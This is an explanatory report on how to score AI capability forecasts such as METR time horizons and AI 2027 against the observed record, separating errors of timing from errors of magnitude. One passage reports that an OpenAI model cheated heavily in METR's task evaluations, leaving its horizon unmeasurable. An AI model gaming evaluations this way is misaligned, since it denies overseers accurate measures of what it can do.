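# Scoring AI capability forecasts against the observed record: separating errors of timing from errors of magnitude

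## What a capability forecast predicts and how it can miss

An AI capability forecast predicts how well AI systems will perform at some kind of work, and by when. Forecasters predict scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), the length of task a system can finish on its own, and milestones such as the automation of programming. Many developers of the most advanced systems have committed to choosing their safeguards based on measured capability, so forecasts of those measurements also help predict when the safeguards will be required.

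Once the predicted date has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with the observed record. If the forecast is a single number, the error is the difference between the predicted and observed values. A forecast of progress over time is harder to score because progress can come earlier or later than predicted, and it can also be larger or smaller than predicted. The usual error scores combine these two errors, so a forecaster who was a year too early can get the same score as one who misjudged how much progress there would be.

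### What forecasters predict

A capability forecast predicts a capability trajectory, which is a measure of AI performance over calendar time. One widely used trajectory comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half of the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025), doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). METR adds new models to the curve in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now at version 1.1, which uses a larger set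 of tasks.

Forecasts mostly concern the frontier curve, the best result that any system has achieved up to each date. This curve never falls, since a weaker new model leaves it unchanged. A reader can therefore use it to find either the level reached by a given date or the date on which some system first reached a given level.

The simplest kind of forecast gives a value for a particular date. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted in April and May 2026 the longest 80% time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five) that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 3 among members of the public. Epoch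 AI helped to analyse predictions for 2025 from 421 people, who also forecast values for a particular date, including benchmark scores.

The panel also forecast when a model would reach a given level of capability, in this case succeeding 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Other forecasts define the level without a score. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) says forecasters usually produce such dates by choosing an indicator, estimating its rate of change and solving for when it crosses a threshold. He argues that the result means little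 until the forecaster also specifies the exact target, the variable against which progress is measured (such as calendar time or training compute) and what counts as crossing the threshold.

Values and dates on the same curve constrain each other. The experts' two medians imply that the horizon more than doubles in the eight months to the end of 2026, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, and then takes another three or four years to grow by about the same factor, from 3.4 to 8 hours. Many panelists may expect such a sharp slowdown, but it could also be an artefact of taking medians on two separate questions. In that case, the combined curve is not any panelist's forecast, and a scorer should be wary of treating it as one.

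Some forecasters predict a whole curve. Kwa and colleagues extend their trend line and find that the horizon passes one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolates an index that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The frontier of that index has risen by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the extrapolation reaches about 4.4 units by October 2028. A curve gives a scorer the most to check, because it predicts a value for every date it covers. But a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a curve will hold. The four models in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fit METR's record about equally well but disagree strongly about the future.

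A dated scenario is a narrative of the future with dates attached to its events. The best-known is AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's later piece, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, stresses that the scenario's writers were never confident of the year 2027. Scenarios mix numerical claims with claims about what companies and governments do. For claims about what companies and governments do, a scorer has to decide what would count as the event happening before judging whether it happened on time.

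### Magnitude error and timing error

F(t) is the level the forecaster predicted for date t, and O(t) is the level observed on that date. The magnitude error at t is F(t) − O(t), which is positive when the forecaster predicted too high a level.

The timing error is measured at a fixed level instead of a fixed date. At level c, it is the predicted date of reaching c minus the observed date, so it is negative when the forecaster expected c too early. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026) uses the same sign convention for river floods, subtracting the time of the observed peak from the time of the predicted one, in steps of six hours. A frontier curve has no peak, so the timing error for capability forecasts uses the date when the curve first crosses c.

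Taken alone, a forecast of a capability's level on one date can have only a magnitude error, and a forecast of the date it will reach one level can have only a timing error. A forecast of the whole curve can have both, which measure the same gap between the predicted and observed curves vertically and horizontally. On the METR trend, a forecaster who predicted twice the observed horizon was also 207 days early. The gap alone does not determine whether to treat this as an error of a factor of two or an error of seven months.

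Comparing a forecast with the outcome at the same date becomes more misleading as the curve gets steeper. *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations* (Seibert, Ehret and Zehe, 2016) points out that scores based on such comparisons can turn a small error in timing into a large error in magnitude. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes an extreme case from household electricity demand. A forecast that predicts a peak of the right height and length, but half an hour early, incurs a "double penalty", once for predicting a peak when there was none and once for missing the peak that came later. A flat forecast with no peak at all can get a better score. A curve that only rises cannot incur the penalty twice, but a short delay on a steep stretch still produces a large error.

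Other fields score different kinds of error separately. The contest in *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (2023) scored the height of each day's peak as a percentage error and its timing in hours, so a predicted peak at 8 pm against an actual one at 6 pm counted as 2. The final also scored the shape of demand around the peak. The idea is older in weather forecasting, where *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors* builds on a 1995 proposal to divide forecast error into a part due to displacement and a remainder.

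### Amplitude, phase and the growth of children

Statisticians who treat whole curves as their data have a more general vocabulary for the same distinction, and their standard illustration is children's growth. In *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*, Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) examine girls' growth rates by age. Girls reach puberty at 11.7 years on average and have a growth spurt with it, but one girl in the illustration has her spurt at about nine and another at about 14. At nine, the first girl is growing at her fastest, while the second is years away from her spurt. Their growth rates differ at that age, but the difference is a poor guide to how strongly either girl grows during her spurt.

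The remedy is to adjust the time axis separately for each girl. Marron and colleagues distinguish clock time, here the girl's actual age, from system time, an internal schedule on which all girls reach puberty at the same age. Each girl has a warping function h that converts system time to clock time. If the schedule puts the growth spurt at 11.7, then h(11.7) is about 9 for the early girl and about 14 for the late one. The function must always increase, so it can stretch or compress a girl's time axis but cannot change the order of events.

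Once the curves are on a common schedule, the spurts line up. The adjustment in timing needed to align them is the phase, and any vertical difference that remains, for instance because one girl's spurt is stronger, is the amplitude. *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* (2026) describes phase as when something happens and amplitude as what happens.

Amplitude error and magnitude error are easy to confuse. Magnitude error compares two curves on the same date, before any alignment, so it can include differences in both timing and height. *Functional Data Analysis* (2023) notes that comparing curves date by date makes sense only if the same date corresponds to the same stage in both. Otherwise, differences in timing look like differences in height.

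The growth data also show that timing and size can be hard to separate. Early spurts tend to be stronger and late ones weaker, so adult height depends little on the spurt's timing or strength. A common cause can thus link timing and size. It is also not always clear what counts as a difference in timing. Some of the girls have several smaller spurts before the pubertal one, and Marron and colleagues suggest that one girl's spurt may look later than another's only because she had two or more smaller spurts first and the other girl had one. That would be a difference in the shape of growth rather than its timing.

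### Two outcomes with the same error

In an invented example, a benchmark is scored from 0 to 100, and forecast F predicts scores of 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80 on five equally spaced dates.

In outcome L (for "late"), progress follows exactly the predicted course, one step behind. The score is still 20 on the second date, then rises to 30, 50 and 70. In outcome S (for "smaller"), progress starts on time from the same 20 but makes only 60% of the predicted gain. By the third date, for instance, F has gained 30 points and S has gained 18, reaching 38.

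| Date | Forecast F | Outcome L | Outcome S | F − L | F − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 26 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 38 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 56 | 10 | 24 |
| Mean absolute error | | | | 12 | 12 |

The mean absolute error is the average size of the magnitude errors, ignoring their sign. Both columns sum to 60, so each has a mean absolute error of 60/5 = 12. Keeping the signs would not distinguish the two outcomes, since F is never below either.

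Even a single well-chosen question can fail to distinguish outcomes L and S. On the fourth date, both are at 50 where the forecast was 70. Both also first reach 50 on that date, one step later than forecast. Scoring only the value on date 4, or only the date of reaching 50, would therefore record the same miss for both. The order of the errors does distinguish them, but averaging removes that information. By the last date, the gap between forecast and outcome has begun to close in L, while in S it is at its widest.

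### Why a user should care which it was

People who use a forecast still know what to prepare for if only its timing is wrong, but may not if its magnitude is wrong. Suppose a company plans to have new safeguards ready by the time systems score 70 on this benchmark. If L happens, the safeguards are ready one step early and sit idle until they are needed. If S happens, the best system scores 56 when the forecast ends, and it is unclear whether any system will ever reach 70. The company may have prepared for the wrong systems, and perhaps neglected the preparations that systems scoring 56 require.

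During 2025, forecasters at the AI Futures Project pushed back their dates for artificial general intelligence but still held that people should be ready for it to arrive soon. In early 2026, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Errors of timing can also do harm. If progress had come a step early, the company would have had no safeguards when it needed them, even if it had understood what was coming. Which error does more harm depends on the decision being made. Seibert and colleagues observe that people defending a dike need to know a flood's magnitude, while reservoir operators need to know its timing. The US Centers for Disease Control asked influenza forecasters to predict the start, peak week, height and duration of a season separately because, according to *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical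 Bayes Framework*, these help officials plan vaccination campaigns, resources and public messages. *A systematic review of studies on forecasting the dynamics of influenza outbreaks* describes a forecast for the 2009 pandemic in Singapore that correctly predicted, a few weeks ahead, a peak at the start of August but overestimated its height. A hospital relying on that forecast would have prepared for the right week but set aside too many beds.

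When observed progress O(t) falls short of a forecast F(t), there are three simple explanations to test. The first is a constant delay d: O(t) = F(t − d). The second is a slower pace p, the years of forecast progress made per calendar year: O(t) = F(p·t), with t counted from the start of the forecast. At a pace of 0.5, progress that was expected to take one year takes two. These are the two simplest changes to the time axis. The third explanation keeps the dates but shrinks the predicted gain to a fraction g, which is 0.6 in the case of S: O(t) = F(0) + g·(F(t) − F(0)).

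A delay, a slower pace and a smaller gain have very different consequences for someone planning ahead. With a delay, the forecast is off by the same number of months throughout. With a slower pace, it is off by more each year. With a smaller gain, the highest predicted levels do not arrive within the forecast's span and may never arrive. In the invented example, the cause is known because it was used to generate the numbers. A scorer working from a real benchmark has only the observed points, often just a handful.

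## Preparing the forecast and the observed record for comparison

To compare a forecast with what happened, a scorer first has to turn both into curves of the same quantity. This takes several small decisions, some of which can change the error by as much as a year of AI progress would. These decisions are best made before looking at the outcome, because afterwards it is hard not to favour the ones that give the expected answer.

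### Which forecast and which systems

A forecast can exist in more than one version. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares METR's 80% time horizon with two of the forecasters' own trajectories. The horizon had advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. Readers saw the graph, but the model is probably closer to what the forecasters believed. A scorer could justify using either, but should choose one and also report the result for the other.

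The scorer also has to decide which AI systems count. METR tracks public frontier models, but it sometimes measures them well after release and skips some entirely. Companies also have unreleased models, which can be more capable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models not yet public. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He thinks that conclusion is wrong once internal models are included. AI 2027 describes its fictional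 company's internal models, so a scorer who checks it against public models may mark a predicted event as late when a company has already built the system.

A frontier curve also covers only the models that someone has tested. The survey of predictions for 2025 included RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems. The final score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better. If so, the median forecast of 1.1, which looks almost perfect, was too low.

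The choice of measure can matter more than any of this. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's time horizon with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, and finds that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks AI can complete. But the tasks in METR's suite differ in kind from OpenAI's internal work. If the forecaster predicted METR's measure, a shortfall on OpenAI's tasks is stronger evidence against the measure's usefulness than against the forecast.

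### Dates, steps and the ends of the window

Each score needs a date, usually the model's release date, because the evaluation date also depends on how busy the evaluators were. METR used release dates in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original paper on time horizons. On a curve that doubles every 131 days, dating a model 60 days later raises its expected level by 37%. For a question about what a leaderboard will show on a given day, the right date is the one on which the score was published.

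A scorer should normally use the frontier curve, because plotting every model would mix in small and cheap ones that nobody expected to set a record. METR's first suite produced horizons for 33 models, of which only 17 were the best at the time. But because the frontier curve never falls, one model's lucky score keeps it too high until another model beats that score.

The frontier is a staircase because it stays flat between releases, while most forecasts are smooth. Some analysts join the points with a line, but this shows capabilities before any system had them. On METR's current suite, o3 (April 2025) has a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 214. Halfway between the two releases, the staircase is still at 121 minutes, while a straight line on a logarithmic axis is at 161, about two months before any model on the suite reached that level. Steps are the safer choice for the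 observed record, although their flat stretches complicate methods that match curves point by point.

The start of the window matters because the predicted gain depends on it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects, the 2025 survey first gave participants a best score of 55.0%. OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the best score to 71.7%, and the organisers updated the survey some weeks after launching it. The median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. AI systems therefore made 78% of the predicted gain measured from 55.0%, but 56% measured from 71.7%.

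The recorded score at the end of the forecast window can also change. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, Epoch AI first reported a final score of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

Scenarios add the problem of vague dates. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by "mid-2025". The AI Futures Project took the best score for that period to be 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* takes "mid-2025" to mean August, lists the same model at 80%, and counts the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at the end of September as a near miss, one month late. The 80% probably comes from a setup that uses more computation on each problem. The forecast was therefore too high by 10.5 points on the first account and by three to five on the second.

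A scorer can turn an entry's vague date into a range, for instance 1 June to 31 August, and compute the timing error from both ends. If the forecast is early relative to one end and late relative to the other, the date is too vague to show whether the forecast was early or late.

### What rescaling changes

The scorer then has to choose a vertical scale. Most forecasters state raw percentages, but these compress differences near 0% and 100%. Converting a score s (as a fraction) to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), stretches both ends, so that going from 50% to 73% is the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% and 100%. For time horizons, analysts usually take the logarithm, so that every doubling counts equally. A combined index such as Epoch's can keep rising after individual benchmarks have reached their ceilings.

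Timing errors do not depend on the choice of scale. Let φ be any strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm. The forecast F(t) is at or above a level c exactly when φ(F(t)) is at or above φ(c), so the forecast first reaches the level on the same date on either scale. The same is true of the observed curve, so the difference between the two dates does not change.

The magnitude error does change. It becomes φ(F(t)) − φ(O(t)), which has the same sign as before but a size that depends on φ. In the five-point example, the late outcome L and the smaller outcome S both had a mean error of 12 points. On other scales they no longer tie:

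| Scale | Mean error, L | Mean error, S |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12 | 12 |
| Log-odds | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Logarithm of the failure rate | 0.28 | 0.31 |

L is the worse miss on the logarithm of the score, while S is worse on the logarithm of the failure rate (the share of problems a system gets wrong). Both scales are reasonable, since the first suits tasks that systems can barely do and the second suits tasks at which they almost always succeed. The timing errors of L and S are the same on all four scales.

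The scale can still affect timing indirectly. Suppose a forecaster predicts a horizon of two hours for one January and eight hours for the next. A straight line between the two points crosses four hours in early May on a linear axis and in early July on a logarithmic one. The average timing error over several levels can also depend on the scale, because levels spaced evenly on one scale are spaced unevenly on another. A scorer should therefore choose the scale before interpolating and specify the levels in advance.

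### Does AI capability have an interval scale?

The size of a magnitude error is meaningful only on an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, where equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured. There is a good argument that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. Benchmark scores rank systems, but going from 40% to 50% may not take the same improvement as going from 80% to 90%.

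Expressing time horizons in hours does not make them a direct measure of capability. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this odd conclusion and has some justification, because the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. But this is a judgement about what capability is, and the measurements cannot confirm it. A main contributor to the time horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), says that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

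The best reply comes from statistical linking. Scores on different benchmarks are not directly comparable, but many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, and the overlap shows how much harder one is than another. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)).

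Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the slope, or how sharply scores on b rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The data do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale, so the researchers set them by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

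The fit uses no dates, yet capability at the frontier rises in roughly a straight line over time. Capability also predicted the logarithm of METR's horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). If two measures built from different tests agree this closely, they probably track something in common.

The intervals between models may not be real, because they depend on the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. A different shape might fit about as well and space the models differently. METR also fits a logistic curve, so the agreement between the two measures is weaker support than it looks. Benchmark designers also aim their tests at current models. If newer tests separate those models more sharply, the index could bend upwards without any change in the pace of progress. The researchers also note that one number cannot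 capture a model that is strong at coding and weak at vision, and that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

Timing errors are safer to score than magnitude errors, because a measure only has to rank systems correctly to show when a threshold was crossed, but it also has to space them correctly to show how large a miss was. It is therefore worth computing the magnitude error on both the forecaster's own scale and one other. If the conclusion differs between the two, it mostly reflects the choice of scale.

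### How much the record itself moves

METR has revised its horizon estimates several times. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes the January 2026 revision, which added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide. A forecast of exactly 138 minutes for GPT-5 matches the old estimate but is 36% below the new one, a gap of about 83 days of progress.

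Costa compared seven systems that have horizons on both suites and found that one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Multiplying old forecasts by a constant is therefore not enough to convert them, because the suites differ in how fast horizons grow as well as in their level. Seven systems are few to base a conversion on, however.

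In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. A penalty term had made the fitted curves of success against task length too shallow, which inflated the horizons of the strongest models. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It left Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, but other reasonable choices still change that figure a lot. Using only the tasks that METR has kept private gives 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success can only improve the model's results, yet it lowers the horizon to about 9 hours because the fitted curve becomes steeper. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

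The most extreme case is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is METR's normal practice according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. According to Tabbit, METR gets about 71 hours if it discards those runs, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The lowest and highest values differ by over four and a half doublings, or about 600 days of progress at METR's rate. The Decoder reports that METR considers none of the three values reliable. A scorer could leave the model out or show the range, but should not pick the value closest to the forecast.

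In November 2026 METR changed its measurements again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Anyone scoring an older forecast against that figure again has to decide how to link the older and newer task suites.

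Ordinary benchmarks have similar problems. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of them. The survey's median forecast for 2025 was 40%, close to the recorded score of 40.7%, but that score came from the uncorrected problems. It is unclear how close the forecast would have been on the corrected set.

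A model's score can depend as much on the software around it as on the problems. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gave the model two scores on the same day. The benchmark consists of interactive environments that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI. A forecast of 80% would be about 17 points too high against the first score and 20 points too low against the second. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so that is the default for comparisons between models.

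Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% have tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests always rejected correct work, a system that solved every problem correctly would score at most 84%, which is below the 85% forecast in AI 2027 and the survey's 88%. Writing about the survey, Epoch AI had doubted that flaws were holding scores near 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. The forecasts may still have been too optimistic, but flaws in the benchmark could explain part of the miss.

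### How independent the measurements are

Costa examined the public record up to 12 August 2026, using 62 systems and 12 benchmark versions. Of the 71 quantitative results he counted, 52 (73%) came from METR's horizon measurements. He calculated that this concentration makes the record equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks favour current models, most of the observed points will be wrong in the same direction, and adding more METR results will not reveal the error.

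The audit also found little data for forecasts that use training compute instead of calendar time. Costa found compute estimates for 43 systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. None of the 35 systems with openly available weights had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate.

Links between benchmarks are estimated from equally few systems. For six models tested on both MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope near 1 on log-odds, so moving to the new test shifts every score by roughly the same amount on that scale. On raw percentages the slope was 1.3. He estimates that it would take 23 to 31 shared systems to reliably detect a 10% departure from a pure shift. Because his sample is a selection, the percentages may differ in a fuller record.

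### What to fix before looking at the outcome

Costa also asks forecasters to publish the benchmark version, test setup and scoring rule along with the forecast. Few do, so the scorer usually has to write these down:

- The version of the forecast, including whether later corrections to it count.
- Which systems count, and whether unreleased ones do.
- Which date each score gets, and the earliest and latest reading of any vague date.
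- The starting value, the end of the window, and steps or interpolation between points.
- The vertical scale, one alternative scale, and the levels at which to compare dates.
- The benchmark version and harness, the date of the copy of the record, and a rule for linking versions if the benchmark changes.
- How to treat cheating, flawed problems and scores on part of a benchmark.

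## Measuring error in score and error in time

With both curves on one graph, the magnitude error on any date is the vertical distance between the curves. To find the timing error, a scorer starts from the observed point on that date and draws a horizontal line back to the date when the forecast reached the same level. The length of this line is the lag, which is the timing error with its sign reversed so that late progress counts as positive.

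In the five-point example, straight lines join the points, so a curve can reach a level between two dates. Outcome S is 56 on date 5. Forecast F rose from 50 on date 3 to 70 on date 4, passing 56 at date 3.3, so S is 1.7 steps late. The table gives the lag on each date and the share of the predicted gain that had occurred by then.

| Date | L | Lag of L | Share of gain, L | S | Lag of S | Share of gain, S |
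|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 0% | 26 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 30 | 1 | 33% | 38 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 4 | 50 | 1 | 60% | 50 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 5 | 70 | 1 | 83% | 56 | 1.7 | 60% |

L is one step behind on every date, while its share of the predicted gain rises from zero to 83%. S keeps 60% of the predicted gain on every date, while its lag grows. It is therefore simpler to describe L as a delay of one step and S as a gain 60% as large as predicted, because those numbers stay constant. Describing L as a smaller gain, or S as a delay, would take a different number on every date.

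It does not prove that explanation, though. A slower pace also describes S fairly well, since a pace of 0.62 reproduces every score to within four points. Noise on a real benchmark could easily hide a difference that small.

### Converting one error into the other

The steepness of the forecast links the two errors. Suppose the forecast reached today's observed level on an earlier date s. The magnitude error today, at date t, is then the ground that the forecast covered between s and t:

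F(t) − O(t) = F(t) − F(s) = (average slope of F from s to t) × (t − s).

The magnitude error is the slope of F times the lag. The errors of L are 10, 20, 20 and 10 points, which are also F's gains in each step. The lag is constant, so the magnitude error grows and shrinks only because F is steeper in the middle.

Using the slope on the final date instead of the average slope is a reasonable shortcut if the slope hardly changes during the lag. For S on date 5, the shortcut underestimates the gap. F gains 10 points in its last step, so the shortcut gives 10 × 1.7 = 17 points, but the true gap is 24 points because F was rising twice as fast earlier in the lag.

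On a logarithmic scale the conversion is especially simple for time horizons. A forecast that doubles every D days is F(t) = F(0)·2^(t/D). If the observed horizon is half the predicted one, then

O(t) = F(t)/2 = F(0)·2^((t − D)/D) = F(t − D),

so half the predicted horizon is exactly one doubling time late. More generally, a horizon that is a fraction r of the predicted one is D·log₂(1/r) late. With a doubling time of 131 days, the rate on METR's suite of January 2026, a horizon at 80% of the forecast is 42 days late and one at a third of the forecast is 208 days late.

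When the real trend is slower than the predicted one, the timing error depends on whether it is measured at the observed level or the predicted level. Suppose a forecaster expected the horizon to double every 131 days and it actually doubles every 207. On the day when the observed horizon is half the predicted one, the timing error at the observed level is 131 days, because the forecast had AI systems reaching that level 131 days earlier. Systems will need another 207 days to reach the level predicted for that day, and this is the timing error at the predicted level. Someone waiting for the predicted capability needs the second number, which is itself a forecast because it assumes that the observed trend will continue.

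### The same area, summed two ways

For curves that never fall, total magnitude error and total timing error are the same quantity, so they cannot be treated as two parts of the forecast's error.

Over a window that ends on date b, we can divide the region between the two curves into thin vertical strips. The height of each strip is the size of the magnitude error on that date, so the region's area is ∫|F(t) − O(t)| dt.

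We can also cut the same region into thin horizontal strips. The strip at level c runs from the date when one curve first reaches c to the date when the other does, so its length is the size of the timing error at c. The area is therefore ∫|T_F(c) − T_O(c)| dc, where T_F(c) and T_O(c) are the dates on which the two curves first reach c. If a curve does not reach c within the window, we use b as its date. The two integrals are equal because they measure the area of the same region.

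The proof also works for staircases. It fails for curves that fall, because a curve could then reach c, drop below it and reach it again.

For F and L, the vertical gaps on the five dates are 0, 10, 20, 20 and 10 points. The four slices between the dates have areas of 5, 15, 20 and 15, which total 55. Horizontally, L is one step late at every level from 20 to 70, which contributes 50. L does not rise above 70 by date 5, when the window closes. Counted only up to that date, its lag shrinks from one step at level 70 to zero at level 80, which contributes the remaining 5.

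A scorer could report the total error of 55 as an average miss of 13.75 points over four steps, or as an average lag of 0.92 steps over 60 points. Each number describes the whole error, so adding them would count the same miss twice. The total alone does not show how much of the error is timing and how much is magnitude, and the same is true for a version of this result for probability distributions.

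The horizontal sum shows how much of the timing error depends on the cut-off. The area is 48 between F and S and 55 between F and L. S and L tie on mean absolute error, but the area gives the last date only half the weight. About half of the 48 lies above 56, at levels S never reached, so the lag there is only a lower bound. For L, the corresponding part is 5 of the 55. This part is worth reporting next to any average lag.

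### Parallel lines and waves

If the forecast and observed curves are straight lines with the same slope, even the pattern of the errors cannot show whether the forecast was wrong about the score or the timing. Let the forecast be F(t) = a + bt and let the observed curve O(t) run g points below it. Then O(t) = F(t) − g = F(t − g/b), so a gap of g points is equivalent to a delay of g/b. The frontier on the Epoch index rises by 0.55 units a year, so a forecast that was consistently 0.55 units too high was also one year early. New data cannot distinguish the two errors while the lines stay parallel, because each new point shows the same gap and the same lag.

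Marron and colleagues use a set of such lines to show that an analyst can attribute all the variation to shifts in time, all of it to differences in level, or any mixture. Other rising curves have a similar ambiguity. Knowing the cause resolves it. In their wine data, the chemical spectra have the same peaks in slightly different places, and acidity is known to move them, so a sideways shift is the natural interpretation. They have no such cause for Montreal winters, so they think the choice between a late spring and a cold year depends on intuition.

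Waves are the opposite case, because their squared error splits exactly. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, study predictions of physical waves, which have an amplitude A and a phase φ (the wave's position in its cycle) at every place. A complex number can hold both. If the prediction has amplitude Â and its phase is off by Δφ, the squared error at one place is

Â² + A² − 2AÂ cos Δφ = (Â − A)² + 4AÂ sin²(Δφ/2).

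The first term contains only the error in amplitude, and the second is zero when the phase is right. Suppose the predicted amplitude is 10, the true amplitude is 8, and the prediction is off by a quarter of a cycle. The amplitude term is then 4 and the phase term is 160, so almost all of the error comes from timing.

Even here the terms are not fully independent, because the amplitudes multiply the phase term. The same delay therefore adds more error when the wave is larger. A wave that is a whole cycle late is also scored as on time. The phase term depends on slope too. For a small delay of fixed length, it grows with the square of the frequency, because a higher-frequency wave is steeper.

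The split works because the complex value contains two numbers for each place, while a benchmark score is only one number. The same split works for an ordinary wave, which has one value at a time, when it is averaged over whole cycles. The wave keeps returning to its peak, so an observer can read its height there whatever the delay. A frontier curve never comes back down, so an observer can't separate height from delay this way.

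### Thresholds, turning points and plateaus

A scorer can also pick events on the curve and score the date and size of each, instead of dividing the total error. The simplest event is crossing a threshold. Marron and colleagues mark two thresholds in their Montreal temperature data: 5°C, at which crops on the Canadian prairies begin to grow, and −7°C, below which ice is strong enough for winter river crossings. A capability threshold is most useful if, like these, it matters to people for reasons outside the data, such as the score at which a company has promised new safeguards.

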